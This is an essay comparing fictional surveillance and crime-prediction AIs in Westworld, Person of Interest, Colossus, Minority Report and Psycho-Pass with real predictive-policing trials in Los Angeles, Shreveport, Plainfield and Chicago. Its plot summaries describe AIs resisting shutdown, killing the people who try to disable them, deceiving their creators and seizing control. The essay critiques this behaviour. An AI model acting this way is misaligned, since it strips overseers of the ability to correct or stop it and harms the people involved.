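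A forecast like this can look accurate while causing the harm it predicts. Suppose that 30 of every 100 high-risk people would become addicted to drugs if they had ordinary jobs, but 60 would if they had no prospects. If Rehoboam predicts 60 cases and denies all 100 people a decent job, its prediction will be correct, but it will have caused half of the addictions. Anyone checking the forecasts would have to let some high-risk people live without restrictions and see what happened to them, and Serac does not intend to do that.

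Some people behave in ways Rehoboam cannot predict or steer. Serac locks up these outliers, including his own brother, and tries to recondition them. The treatment worked on only a few, including Caleb. He and his friend Francis then hunted other outliers, taking a pill that suppressed their memories of the work, until Rehoboam manipulated Caleb into killing Francis. Caleb remembers none of this when he meets Dolores.

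Faucheux's *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3 (2016, TV)* (2021) describes Rehoboam as a system of eugenic population control that gets the most labour out of people. "Eugenic" is fair, since the system decides who may have children. The labour claim fits Dempsey better than Serac, who is trying to keep the species alive and shows little interest in profit. Faucheux also finds Serac's story cartoonish, partly because the series never explains why somebody destroyed Paris.

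Serac's aim may also explain why the season shows more war, inequality and lack of healthcare than Wrong Questions argues there should be if a single AI runs the world to save humanity from itself. Rehoboam protects humanity as a whole, which can survive a lot of poverty, and Caleb gains very little from this protection. Wrong Questions suggests that an unequal society might even be easier to control.

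Rehoboam also makes mistakes. Serac exposes a host posing as the executive Charlotte Hale because she has recorded a message for her young son during a crisis, which, according to Rehoboam, the real Hale would never have done. Yet Wrong Questions notes that an earlier flashback shows the real Hale doing just that, and complains that the series leaves unclear whether this is a plot hole. If the contradiction is deliberate, Serac caught an impostor by using a false forecast, and the success would only increase his trust in Rehoboam.

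Dolores's ally sends everyone in the world their own profile, and riots break out. Near the end, Maeve, a host who has been working for Serac, discovers that he wears a hidden earpiece and has been repeating Rehoboam's words. Serac gave up his own judgement but let everyone believe he was in charge, whereas Greer at least asked Samaritan openly for its commands.

Dolores has arranged for Caleb to take control of Rehoboam. She chose him because he once stopped other soldiers from raping hosts. Serac and Rehoboam warn that humanity will destroy itself without guidance. Caleb tells Rehoboam to erase itself. Wrong Questions finds this choice between safety and freedom facile, and compares it to the ending of the computer game *Deus Ex*.

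The choice also leaves out an option, in which Caleb keeps the forecasts but ends the secret restrictions, so that people can see the predictions and dispute them. He decides for everyone without asking them, much as Finch does when he releases his virus. The prediction of extinction comes from the AI whose survival is at stake, which is a good reason to doubt it, though another character, Bernard, concludes that Rehoboam was only delaying a collapse.

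Deleting Rehoboam doesn't leave people free for long. *Review of Westworld, season 4* (Meinecke, 2023) describes how the next season jumps ahead seven years, when the host version of Hale is trying to build a perfect world for hosts at the expense of humans. This is close to Greer's warning to Finch that somebody would build another AI, except that Hale, the next ruler, already exists when Caleb orders the deletion.

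### Project Insight

Project Insight, in *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*, is a plan to kill people based on an algorithm's predictions about them. Officials at SHIELD, a fictional security agency, believe the project's three armed flying carriers will stop attacks before they happen. Hydra, a fascist group that has secretly taken over much of the agency, intends to use the carriers against anyone likely to resist it. The algorithm identifies these people from their bank records, medical histories, emails and calls.

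Alexander Pierce, Hydra's leader within the agency, is willing to kill 20 million people to bring order to 7 billion. He considers the deaths, fewer than three in every thousand people, a small loss for what they would achieve. Like Serac, he protects an order rather than the individuals in it. Captain America and his friends replace the chips that aim the carriers' guns, so the carriers shoot each other down.

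The algorithm in this case does what its operators want, but the loyal officials have misunderstood who those operators are. Nolan has a similar worry about real AI. In Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), he says he is afraid of "humans misusing or being misled by these technologies", not of the robot Dolores.

### Protectors that people know about

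In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the US President proudly announces that a computer now controls the country's nuclear weapons. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own reactor to keep enemies from interfering with it, but this also prevents anyone else from doing so. Finch also put the Machine's code out of reach, but he did not give it control of nuclear weapons.

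Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks to be connected to it. The two computers soon develop a language that nobody else understands. When the leaders cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments hurry to restore the link, but one missile destroys a Siberian town. They tell the public that a meteorite hit it.

When the people responsible for Colossus try to disable it by overloading it, it has them executed. A secret attempt to disarm its missiles also fails. Colossus waits until it is addressing the whole world, then detonates two of them, killing thousands of people. It offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead", and tells Forbin that he will come to love it.

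Colossus was built to prevent war, and it arguably succeeds, since the two superpowers can no longer fight one. It hides much less than Samaritan does. Everyone knows who is in charge and what will happen if they disobey, but they still have no way to refuse. Making a guardian public helps people only if they can also stop it or change its orders.

*Mrs. Davis*, a comedy drama created by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, depicts a gentler, public AI. Billions of people listen to Mrs. Davis through earpieces and carry out tasks for it. Simone, a nun who refuses to use it, agrees to look for the Holy Grail on condition that the AI shuts down afterwards. She learns that its programmer originally wrote it as an app for a chicken-wing restaurant chain, and that this is why it tries to please its users.

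Mrs. Davis keeps its promise and shuts down. Unlike Rehoboam's subjects, its users had agreed to follow it, but they had consented only to the help they received. Nobody had told them what it was trying to achieve, and its own programmer had not foreseen where that aim would lead.

### Who is left to switch it off?

The sonar in *The Dark Knight* is the clearest case of a hidden protective system that works and causes no further harm. It turns every phone in Gotham City into a microphone that maps its surroundings with sound. Lucius Fox, who runs Batman's company, is appalled, and Semafor quotes him as saying, "This is too much power." He agrees to operate the system once but says he will resign if it remains.

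Batman sets up the surveillance machine so that only Fox can use it. After they catch the Joker, Fox types in his own name and the machine destroys itself. CinemaBlend's *The Dark Knight Plotline Christopher Nolan Thought Was Way Too Far Fetched* describes Fox's joy at its destruction. Batman wanted the power, but he gave control of it to the person who most disliked it. That is a better safeguard than Batman's own good intentions, though it still depends on one man's character. Nobody asked the phones' owners for permission.

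Fox can also destroy the sonar more easily than Finch could destroy the Machine, because Batman needs the sonar for only one night. In Gizmodo's *Jonathan Nolan tells us why Person of Interest embraces the surveillance technology*, an interview from around the start of the series, Nolan says he wrote the film's material in 2005, when mass surveillance was still "a question". By the time of *Person of Interest*, he considered it "a given". He says Finch has built the Machine and "can't take it back". Finch therefore has to find a way to live with it.

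The systems that go wrong tend to begin by removing whoever could stop them. ARIIA kills Ethan Shaw because of the lock he placed on it, and Colossus has programmers shot for trying to disable it. Serac kills his business partner and imprisons his brother on Rehoboam's behalf. All three systems have a protective aim, but in the exceptions a person can still stop the system. Batman gives Fox the means to destroy the sonar, and the Machine leaves the password for Finch to say, though it had deceived him before.

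The exceptions are few, but that is weak evidence of how often a real hidden guardian would go wrong. Writers need a conflict, and a computer that turns on people supplies one. Nolan told Semafor that since *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) audiences have expected a ship's computer to go bad and take over the mission, which is why he made the robots in *Interstellar* loyal and brave. He could do that because the crew already had a dying Earth and a dangerous journey to deal with. In a thriller about a secret surveillance system, the system is usually the most dangerous thing in the story, and if it simply protected people, the hero would have little to do.

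## How does crime prediction work on screen, and what does it assume?

On screen, people who are warned of a future crime often practise pre-crime, which means acting against someone for a predicted crime they have not committed. The science fiction writer Philip K. Dick coined the word, and Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report* (2002) is loosely based on his 1956 story "The Minority Report". In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, which began in 2012, a secretive network scores everyone's likelihood of committing a crime. The Machine in *Person of Interest* also predicts violence, but gives its users much less information.

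### A vision, a score and a number

*Minority Report* takes place in Washington in 2054. Three psychics called precogs have visions of coming murders, and officers of a police department called Precrime search the images for clues to where each killing will happen. They usually have four days' warning of a planned murder, according to Filmsite's *Greatest Film Scenes*, but far less for a crime of passion. Judges watch by video link and approve each arrest as a formality. The accused takes no part and has no defence. Precrime then keeps him in an induced coma indefinitely.

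The first person Precrime arrests in *Minority Report* is Howard Marks, who is standing over his wife and her lover with a pair of scissors. He protests that he only wanted to scare her. The officers disregard this because precogs "do not see what you intend to do, only what you will do", a line quoted on Movie Mistakes' *Minority Report* page.

In *Psycho-Pass*, the prediction concerns a person's state of mind, not a particular crime. Street scanners read the mental condition of everyone who passes, and a network called the Sibyl System turns the readings into a score, the Crime Coefficient. Nakamura's *Emancipation in postmodernity* (2017) compares these readings to checks of blood pressure or cholesterol. Anyone who scores above 100 becomes a "latent criminal", even if they have planned no crime. The usual consequences are therapy, imprisonment or both, according to the Encyclopedia of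 Science Fiction's entry on *Psycho-Pass*. In the isolation facilities, latent criminals live in padded cells, take medication, and are sedated with gas if their readings get worse.

The police kill some of them instead of jailing them. Officers carry guns called Dominators, which read the target's score and fire only with Sibyl's approval. Sibyl also decides whether the shot will paralyse or kill, but the officer can still refuse to pull the trigger. In the first episode, a man has kidnapped and raped a woman, and the trauma raises her own score so high that Sibyl treats her as a likely criminal and allows the police to kill her. Shinya Kogami, a latent criminal who works for the police, takes aim at her. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first day, paralyses Kogami and saves the woman's life by speaking gently to her until her score falls.

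The public knows about Sibyl and mostly welcomes it. Sibyl also chooses people's careers, and Cervelli, in an article on the series, argues that the happiness it promises depends on people accepting these roles uncritically. The public does not know what Sibyl is made of. Siddiqui (2026), in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, describes a network of human brains taken from "criminally asymptomatic" people, whose scores stay low whatever they do. One brain belongs to the man behind a series of murders that the police never solved. The network offers a place to another asymptomatic killer, Shogo Makishima, who turns it down. Tsunemori has already watched him murder her friend while her Dominator would not fire at him. After she learns what Sibyl is made of, she keeps working for it because she thinks society would collapse without it.

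The Machine's number doesn't show whether the person will be a victim or a perpetrator, so Finch's team has to investigate before it can step in. Victims usually go home, while perpetrators may end up in jail or dead.

### If nobody dies, what shows that anyone would have?

Danny Witwer, a Justice Department agent auditing Precrime, objects that it arrests people who have broken no law. John Anderton, Precrime's chief, rolls a wooden ball towards him, and Witwer catches it. In the dialogue on IMDb, Witwer says he caught it "because it was going to fall". Anderton replies that catching it doesn't change the fact that it was going to fall.

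Anderton is trying to answer the paradox of prevention. A successful arrest removes the very event that would have proved the prediction right. (Epidemiologists use the similar phrase "prevention paradox" for something else, which is that most cases of a disease can come from people at low risk.)

The ball is a poor comparison for a predicted murder because, as the film scholar Dean Kowalski points out, a ball has no free will. Witwer also has good evidence that the ball would fall, since he has seen plenty of things fall when nobody caught them. Precrime could get similar evidence about the precogs only by letting some predicted murders go ahead, which no decent police force would do.

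Under Precrime, planned murders have almost disappeared from Washington in six years. This is good evidence that the arrests prevent murders, but not that every prisoner would have killed. Suppose a city used to have 400 murders a year, each by a different person, and now makes 600 arrests a year and has no murders. If the murders would otherwise have continued at the same rate, at least 200 of each year's prisoners would not have killed anyone, and nobody can tell which ones. The scissors are better evidence against Marks himself, but when officers have four days' warning, they may arrest someone who has not yet picked up a weapon.

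In *Minority Report*, Precrime fails to stop three predicted murders. In one, the precogs foresee Anderton killing Leo Crow, a man he has never met. Anderton goes on the run and finds Crow's hotel room, where photographs suggest that Crow abducted Anderton's missing son. Anderton nearly shoots Crow, then decides to arrest him. Crow admits that someone hired him to plant the photographs, and kills himself so that his family will be paid.

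Lamar Burgess, the director of Precrime, is behind this, and he is hiding a murder of his own. Anne Lively wanted her daughter Agatha, the most gifted precog, back. Burgess hired a man to try to kill Lively, waited for Precrime to arrest him, and then killed her himself in the same way. The precogs foresaw this murder too, but the technicians mistook the vision for an echo of the earlier one and deleted it. When Anderton exposes Burgess, the precogs foresee Burgess killing Anderton, but Burgess kills himself instead. Spielberg has said that he would oppose a real Precrime because the people in charge would abuse it, and Burgess abuses it even though the precogs were right about Lively.

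The precogs were wrong about Anderton and Burgess, who both knew what had been predicted. Marks did not know until the police arrived. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that knowing a prediction allows someone to escape it. If so, Precrime might have prevented some murders by telephoning the future killers instead of putting them in comas. But telling someone can also backfire. Anderton would probably never have met Crow if he had not been trying to clear his name.

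Sibyl seems to avoid the paradox because its score measures a person's present state, so the police don't need a murder to confirm it. But they treat a high score as a forecast when they lock people up, and the series gives some evidence of how well it predicts crime. The woman in the first episode calms down within minutes. The police also employ latent criminals, known as Enforcers, to hunt other suspects. They are the series' closest thing to a test of what high-scoring people do when released, though armed inspectors supervise them. Several work for years without murdering anyone, but Kogami eventually leaves the police and kills Makishima. Siddiqui adds that some people commit crimes after Sibyl labels them because they feel they have nothing left to lose. The label can therefore help cause the crime it predicts, as Rehoboam's forecasts can in *Westworld*.

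Sibyl's defenders also have a reason to hide its failures. When Inspector Ginoza reports flaws in the system, his superior, Kasei, tells him that public trust in its perfection matters more than whether it works perfectly. According to Nakamura, Ginoza agrees to submit a new report. In the second season, Kirito Kamui objects that Sibyl cannot be just if it never judges itself. Surgeons rebuilt his body from parts of many people after a plane crash, and Sibyl cannot read him. With Tsunemori's help, he gets a Dominator pointed at the network.

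Finch's team has a more practical answer to the paradox. They usually follow a person until somebody acts, so they often get ordinary evidence of a crime. In the first episode they record Diane Hansen ordering a murder, which is a serious offence whether or not the victim dies. This approach works less well when the team's own involvement changes events. Nobody was threatening Congressman McCourt until the team received his number and began to consider killing him.

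### How accurate would the prediction have to be?

Finch says his information is never wrong, and Precrime's slogan is "It works". Such accuracy is much harder to achieve than it sounds because murder has a low base rate, meaning that killers are rare in the whole population before anyone applies a test. A false positive here is someone the system names as a killer who would not have killed.

In a hypothetical city of 8,000,000 people, 400 will kill someone this year, so the base rate is 1 in 20,000. The city's prediction system, far better than any that real police have, flags 99% of the killers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

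- It correctly names 0.99 × 400 = 396 killers.
- It wrongly names 0.001 × 7,999,600, or about 8,000 other people.
- The share of named people who are killers is 396 ÷ (396 + 8,000), or about 5%.

The company selling this system could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate, because it misjudges only about 8,000 people out of 8,000,000. Yet the police would arrest about twenty harmless people for every killer. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of killers the system catches and *f* is its false positive rate, then

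share of named people who are killers = *bs* ÷ [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Catching more killers barely helps, because even if the system found all 400, they would still be only about 5% of the people it named. The false positive rate matters more because it applies to almost the whole city. For 90% of the named people to be killers, the list could include no more than 44 harmless people alongside the 396 killers. That requires a false positive rate of 44 ÷ 7,999,600, or about 5.5 in a million.

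| False positive rate | Harmless people named | Killers named | Share who are killers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 8,000 | 396 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 800 | 396 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 80 | 396 | 83% |
| 5.5 in 1,000,000 | about 44 | 396 | 90% |

Using three precogs could in theory solve this problem. If each had the error rates in the example and their mistakes were unrelated, the probability that all three would wrongly name a given person would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. In this city, that would happen to someone about once in 125 years, and the precogs would still agree on 97% of the killers.

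In the film, however, the three precogs work as a group mind and can all make the same mistake. Anderton searches Agatha's memory for a different vision of Crow's murder and finds none, so all three were apparently wrong about him. When one precog does disagree with the others, Precrime deletes her vision, the "minority report" of the title, to protect the precogs' reputation, and so loses its best warning of a false positive.

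Sibyl has the added problem of testing people repeatedly. If it scanned everyone once a day with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and each day's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31% of people, at least once a year. It would more likely make repeated errors about the same people, such as those who are often anxious. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but those who were would have little chance of staying out of the isolation facilities.

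The Machine's task is slightly easier, because it can identify victims as well as killers. If each killer has one victim, 800 people in the city will be involved in a murder. With the same error rates, about 9% of the Machine's numbers would belong to these people. But it would produce nearly 8,800 numbers a year, or 24 a day, and Finch's small team can spend days on one. The team would have to ignore almost all the numbers, so someone would again have to decide which people were irrelevant. The series avoids this problem by making the Machine almost infallible.

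### What happens when the number is wrong?

If all three systems flagged the same 8,000 harmless people, Precrime would put them in comas. Sibyl would lock most of them up and might have some killed. Finch's team, if it were large enough, would watch them for a few days, find nothing and leave.

An inquiry does less harm partly because it is a second test. Suppose that investigators clear 99% of the harmless people and keep suspecting 95% of the killers. The list shrinks from about 8,400 people to 456, of whom 376, or 82%, are killers. The investigators wrongly clear 20 killers, but nobody loses their freedom before the second test. Precrime has no second test, because its officers look for where the murder will happen and do not check whether the vision is true.

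Because investigators can't tell from the number whether the person is a victim or a killer, they also have a reason to protect that person until they know more. A bodyguard nearby can help a victim and may get in a killer's way. If the person is neither, the bodyguard does little harm. An officer who has been told that someone is a killer has much less reason to wait before acting.

This advantage depends on who receives the number. Government agents tried to kill Owen Matthews when they got his. It also depends on investigators being willing to conclude that the number is wrong. If Reese believes the Machine never makes mistakes, he may keep looking for a plot that does not exist, and someone who searches a stranger's private life for long enough will probably find something suspicious. But doubting the Machine can be dangerous too. Reese dismissed the number of Jeff Blackwell, who later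 killed Root.

Even a careful investigation that clears someone does harm. If Finch's team investigated 8,000 harmless people the way Reese investigated Hansen, it would commit thousands of burglaries, and its hidden cameras would also record those people's families and lovers. Precrime's judges approve almost anything, but its prisoners' families at least know who took them. People Finch's team watches by mistake may never find out, so they cannot complain, and nobody outside the team can count the mistakes.

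## What have real predictive policing systems achieved?

In predictive policing, police use statistical models to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Most real systems forecast places, such as the city blocks where a burglary is most likely on a given night. A few rank people by their risk of violence, which is closer to what the Machine does. Neither kind has come near the accuracy of the systems on screen, and police have often been unsure what to do with the forecasts. The most promising results come from Chicago, where a programme offered men at high risk of gun violence a job and therapy.

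### How PredPol forecasts places

PredPol was a Californian company whose software drew small boxes on a map each day for officers to patrol when they had time. It renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the software's model, which comes from the study of earthquakes. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely for a while, a burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely, perhaps because the thief found the first one easy and comes back.

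The model divides a city into squares 150 metres across and estimates a rate of crime for each:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate in square n at time t, and μₙ is the square's background rate, which reflects lasting features such as a badly lit car park. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in that square, where tᵢ is the time of the crime. On average each crime triggers θ more, and ω controls how fast the increase fades.

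Suppose a square normally has 0.02 crimes a day, or about one every seven weeks. Let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1 per day. Immediately after a burglary, the rate rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles it to 0.04. The increase falls to about 0.01 after a week and 0.001 after a month. In total, the burglary directly triggers 0.2 further crimes on average. If θ were above 1, the chain of triggered crimes could continue forever.

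The software has to estimate which crimes triggered others, because it isn't given that information. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate, for each crime, the probability that an earlier one triggered it. It then recalculates the three values from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. Every morning it does this with the past year's crime reports, ranks the squares and shows officers the top 20. It needs only the time, place and type of each crime, so it cannot predict who might commit the next one.

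### Did the patrols reduce crime in Los Angeles?

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately chose squares, and a random draw decided which map officers got for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. The trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and totaled 510 days across the three divisions.

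The software predicted where crimes would happen better than the analysts did. On days when officers had its maps, 4.2% of crimes happened inside its squares, compared with 2.2% in the places the analysts chose on days when officers had theirs. In Kent, in south-east England, officers never saw the maps, so patrols could not affect the result. The software's squares there covered only about a thousandth of the land, but 9.8% of crimes in one division and 6.8% in another happened inside them, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the places the analyst chose.

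The squares the software picked changed little, though. In one Los Angeles division, 97% were the same the next day, and 62% were the same a month later. The software was mostly finding places with long-standing trouble. That is useful, and saved the analysts up to two hours' work a day, but it is a much smaller achievement than predicting a particular crime.

The trials' best-known result is a 7.4% reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by comparing days on which officers spent more or less time in the squares. On the software's days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the estimated 58 if nobody had patrolled the squares. Crime was not 7.4% lower on the software's days than on the analysts' days.

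Officers received a randomly chosen map, but the time they spent patrolling was not random. They went to the squares on the map when they had no calls to answer, and a day with little crime leaves more time for that. Some of the link between patrols and low crime may therefore exist because low crime allows more patrolling.

The trials show that the software was better than the analysts at choosing places, but they also leave open whether it prevented more crime. Patrols of the analysts' squares were associated with about half as large a reduction as patrols of the software's squares, and the analysts' reduction was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates, 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 0.67 if the estimates are independent.

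The paper discloses that two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisers. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, part of a database that grades policing studies, rates the trials "Very Rigorous" and the method effective. The rating for rigor is fair for the test of accuracy, but the rating for effectiveness depends on the much less reliable estimate of crimes prevented.

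### Shreveport and Plainfield

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own forecasting model in 2012, and RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the experiment. The city randomly chose three of six districts with high property crime to use the forecasts. The model used past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the time of year. Its maps marked squares orange if they had a 40–60% chance of at least one property crime in the next month, and red if the chance was higher. The other three districts kept sending officers to places where crimes had recently clustered. Officers in both groups could work paid overtime on these patrols.

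RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime more than the old method did. In the first four months, though, property crime in two of the forecast districts fell by an average of 35% compared with their controls. Officers there were working many extra hours, questioning people who broke minor rules and looking for witnesses immediately after burglaries. Over the whole trial, the monthly hours dropped by more than 60%, and the improvement disappeared. The third forecast district used different tactics and saw no significant change.

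This pattern suggests that the extra police work mattered more than the maps, though data from two districts over four months cannot establish that. Officers may also have learned little from the maps, since the predicted hot spots changed so slowly that staff needed to run the model only once a month. The National Institute of Justice funded the trial, and its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* concludes that it is hard to judge from Shreveport whether forecasts are worth adopting.

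With only six districts, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In Ratcliffe's (2020) Philadelphia experiment, patrols by marked cars appeared to reduce property crime in the forecast areas, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that this experiment also lacked statistical power.

In Plainfield, New Jersey, the police paid $20,500 for their first year of PredPol's software and hardly used it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a police captain who doubted it had made the department more effective and thought the money might have gone to a mentoring programme for young people. Officials said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. This made Plainfield a good place to check the forecasts' accuracy, because officers were not deterring crime in the predicted areas by patrolling them in response.

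The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the town's crime reports. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime. The software correctly predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes it was supposed to predict, or 10%.

The 0.5% success rate is low mostly because there were so many forecasts, about 70 for every relevant crime. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched a different forecast, the rate would have been only 1.4%. The Los Angeles trials did little better by this measure. The software drew roughly 8,700 squares for the days when officers used its maps, and 81 crimes happened inside them, a rate of just under 1%. Performance may therefore have been fairly similar in both cases, although the first is notorious as a failure and the second is celebrated as a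 success.

The Markup judged the Plainfield forecasts "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". It could compare them only with reported crimes, and Americans report fewer than half of the violent and property crimes they suffer, so some forecasts that looked wrong may have been correct. It also asked 37 other police departments whether any arrest had come directly from one of PredPol's predictions, and none could name one. PredPol aimed to deter crime rather than catch criminals, so the lack of known arrests does not prove that it failed. Precrime's officers, by contrast, use a prediction to catch Howard Marks.

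### How a forecast can confirm itself

Forecasts can also affect the crime records that later forecasts depend on. Police find more crime where they look for it, the software learns from what they find, and then it sends them back to the same place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves with a mathematical model that this can happen regardless of the true crime rates.

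Suppose two neighbourhoods, East and West, have equal amounts of crime, but police records happen to contain 60 crimes in East and 40 in West. Each day one patrol goes to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime and finds one offence. After 100 days, the records show 160 crimes in East and still 40 in West. Anyone checking the forecasts against these records would think it had been right to favour East, because no patrol had gone to West.

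Crime reports from residents reduce the problem but don't remove it. If people in each neighbourhood also report one crime a day, the totals after 100 days are 260 and 140. East's share of recorded crime is then 65% instead of 80%, but it should be 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that police can prevent the loop by adjusting the data before the software uses it. In this example, they could count the crimes found per patrol instead of the total, and occasionally send a patrol to West to collect data there.

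Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crimes. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts that the algorithm marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hot spots. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. New arrests in those neighbourhoods would then have been added to the data, making drug crime there look even more concentrated.

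The Oakland study is a harsh test because it used drug offences, most of which police discover by searching for them. In Los Angeles, PredPol's method used burglaries and thefts, which police usually learn about from victims. Police there made more arrests in the squares chosen by the software than in those chosen by analysts, but the higher crime rate in the software's squares could explain the difference. In 11 departments that shared their arrest records, The Markup found that an area's arrest rate was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. These results suggest that the feedback loop was weak in practice, perhaps because many officers ignored the forecasts.

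A system can treat neighbourhoods unequally even without a feedback loop. The Markup found that in 38 jurisdictions the software disproportionately sent officers to areas with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Some of these areas may have had more crime, but Black, Latino and poorer victims are also more likely to report it, so areas with equal crime would not get equal forecasts. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders, told The Markup that wrongly predicting crime is harmful in itself, because bad things can happen wherever police are sent.

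People can act on a forecast about a place without more policing. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes first, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. These changes address a cause of the assaults without anyone having to stop or question residents.

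### Chicago's list of likely victims

On March 26, 2013, the Chicago Police Department produced the first version of its Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people who were among the most likely to be murdered, according to a computer model. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examines what happened to them over the following year.

The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, which relied on two counts. The first was how many of the people arrested with someone were later murdered. The second was how many later murder victims had been arrested with that person's fellow arrestees. A man arrested in 2010 with a friend who was murdered in 2012 would have one link of the first kind. The model added up the links over five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and the predicted risk rose faster as links accumulated. For a few people, the predicted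 risk was thousands of times higher than the general public's. The designers did not trust numbers that large, so they capped the score at "500+".

The idea behind the list was reasonable, because people whose associates have been murdered are at higher risk themselves. The model predicted victims, but the list, like the Machine's numbers, did not distinguish people who were only in danger from those who were dangerous to others. The police called everyone on it a "person of interest" and left district commanders to decide what to do.

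Finch's team would have watched these people day and night, but Chicago's commanders had almost no instructions. Most did little more than tell officers to contact people on the list, either by visiting them at home or by talking to them if they happened to see them. At more than two-thirds of the commanders' progress presentations, nobody mentioned the list. One of the 22 districts did more, sending its commander with someone from a charity to warn people of their risk and offer them services.

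Chicago had 405 murders over the next year, and only three of the victims were among the 426 people on the list. The method could not have found most of the others, because 338 of them had no recorded link to an earlier victim. The murder rate for people on the list was 0.7%, which was 233 times the rate for Chicagoans without a criminal record.

Police staff had left some people with high scores off the list, so Saunders and colleagues could compare people on it with similar people who were not. Being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but it did bring more attention from the police. People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this is based on just nine arrests among them.

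The police department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues think this is more likely than the alternative, that the extra police attention provoked people into violence. If so, the list may have helped solve some shootings. But the people arrested were not necessarily guilty, and police had used a list of likely victims as a list of suspects without a court reviewing it. The Machine's numbers are safe from this misuse only as long as they go to someone like Finch.

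The designers kept improving the model and later reported that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This was much better than the first version's record, though the figure included both shooters and victims.

### Predicting who will be shot, and offering a job

The nearest real equivalent to Finch's work on irrelevant numbers also comes from Chicago. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate each person's risk of being shot over the next 18 months. They used police records of arrests and victimisation for almost 644,000 people, far more information than the two counts used to make the first list.

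Heller and colleagues then tested the predictions on data that the model had not learned from. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% (about 85 people) were shot within 18 months, which is 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. That is a remarkable result for such a rare event, but roughly 415 were not shot. This many errors would be intolerable if police locked these people up, but they matter much less when the response is an offer of help.

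Heller and colleagues found that the model did not, on average, exaggerate the risk for groups that police stop more often, which can happen when predictions use police data. The demographic make-up of the predicted victims almost exactly matched that of the actual victims. One likely reason is that the model predicts gunshot injuries, which hospitals report to the police. Records of these injuries therefore depend much less on where officers patrol than records of drug arrests do.

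Heller and colleagues do not want police to use the predictions to choose targets, for legal, ethical and practical reasons. They suggest giving the predictions to social services instead. By their calculation, a programme that halved the risk for the 500 people ranked highest would be worth up to $190,900 per person, because shootings are so costly to society. This assumes that such a programme exists, and creating one is much harder than ranking people by risk.

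Chicago's Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) offered men an 18-month job together with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble. The programme was for men at high risk of committing gun violence, suffering it, or both, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evaluation of the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) to Prevent Violence*, and its staff, like Finch, did not need to know which risk each man faced.

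*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 2,456 men. An algorithm identified some of them. Outreach workers, who knew the neighbourhoods and often the men themselves, referred others, and a third group came from jails and prisons. Over 20 months, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group, who were not offered the programme.

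About 55% of the men offered a place started the programme. The offer made no statistically significant difference to the trial's main measure, which combined three kinds of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and murders, one of the three, fell by 65%, but the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes they had tested.

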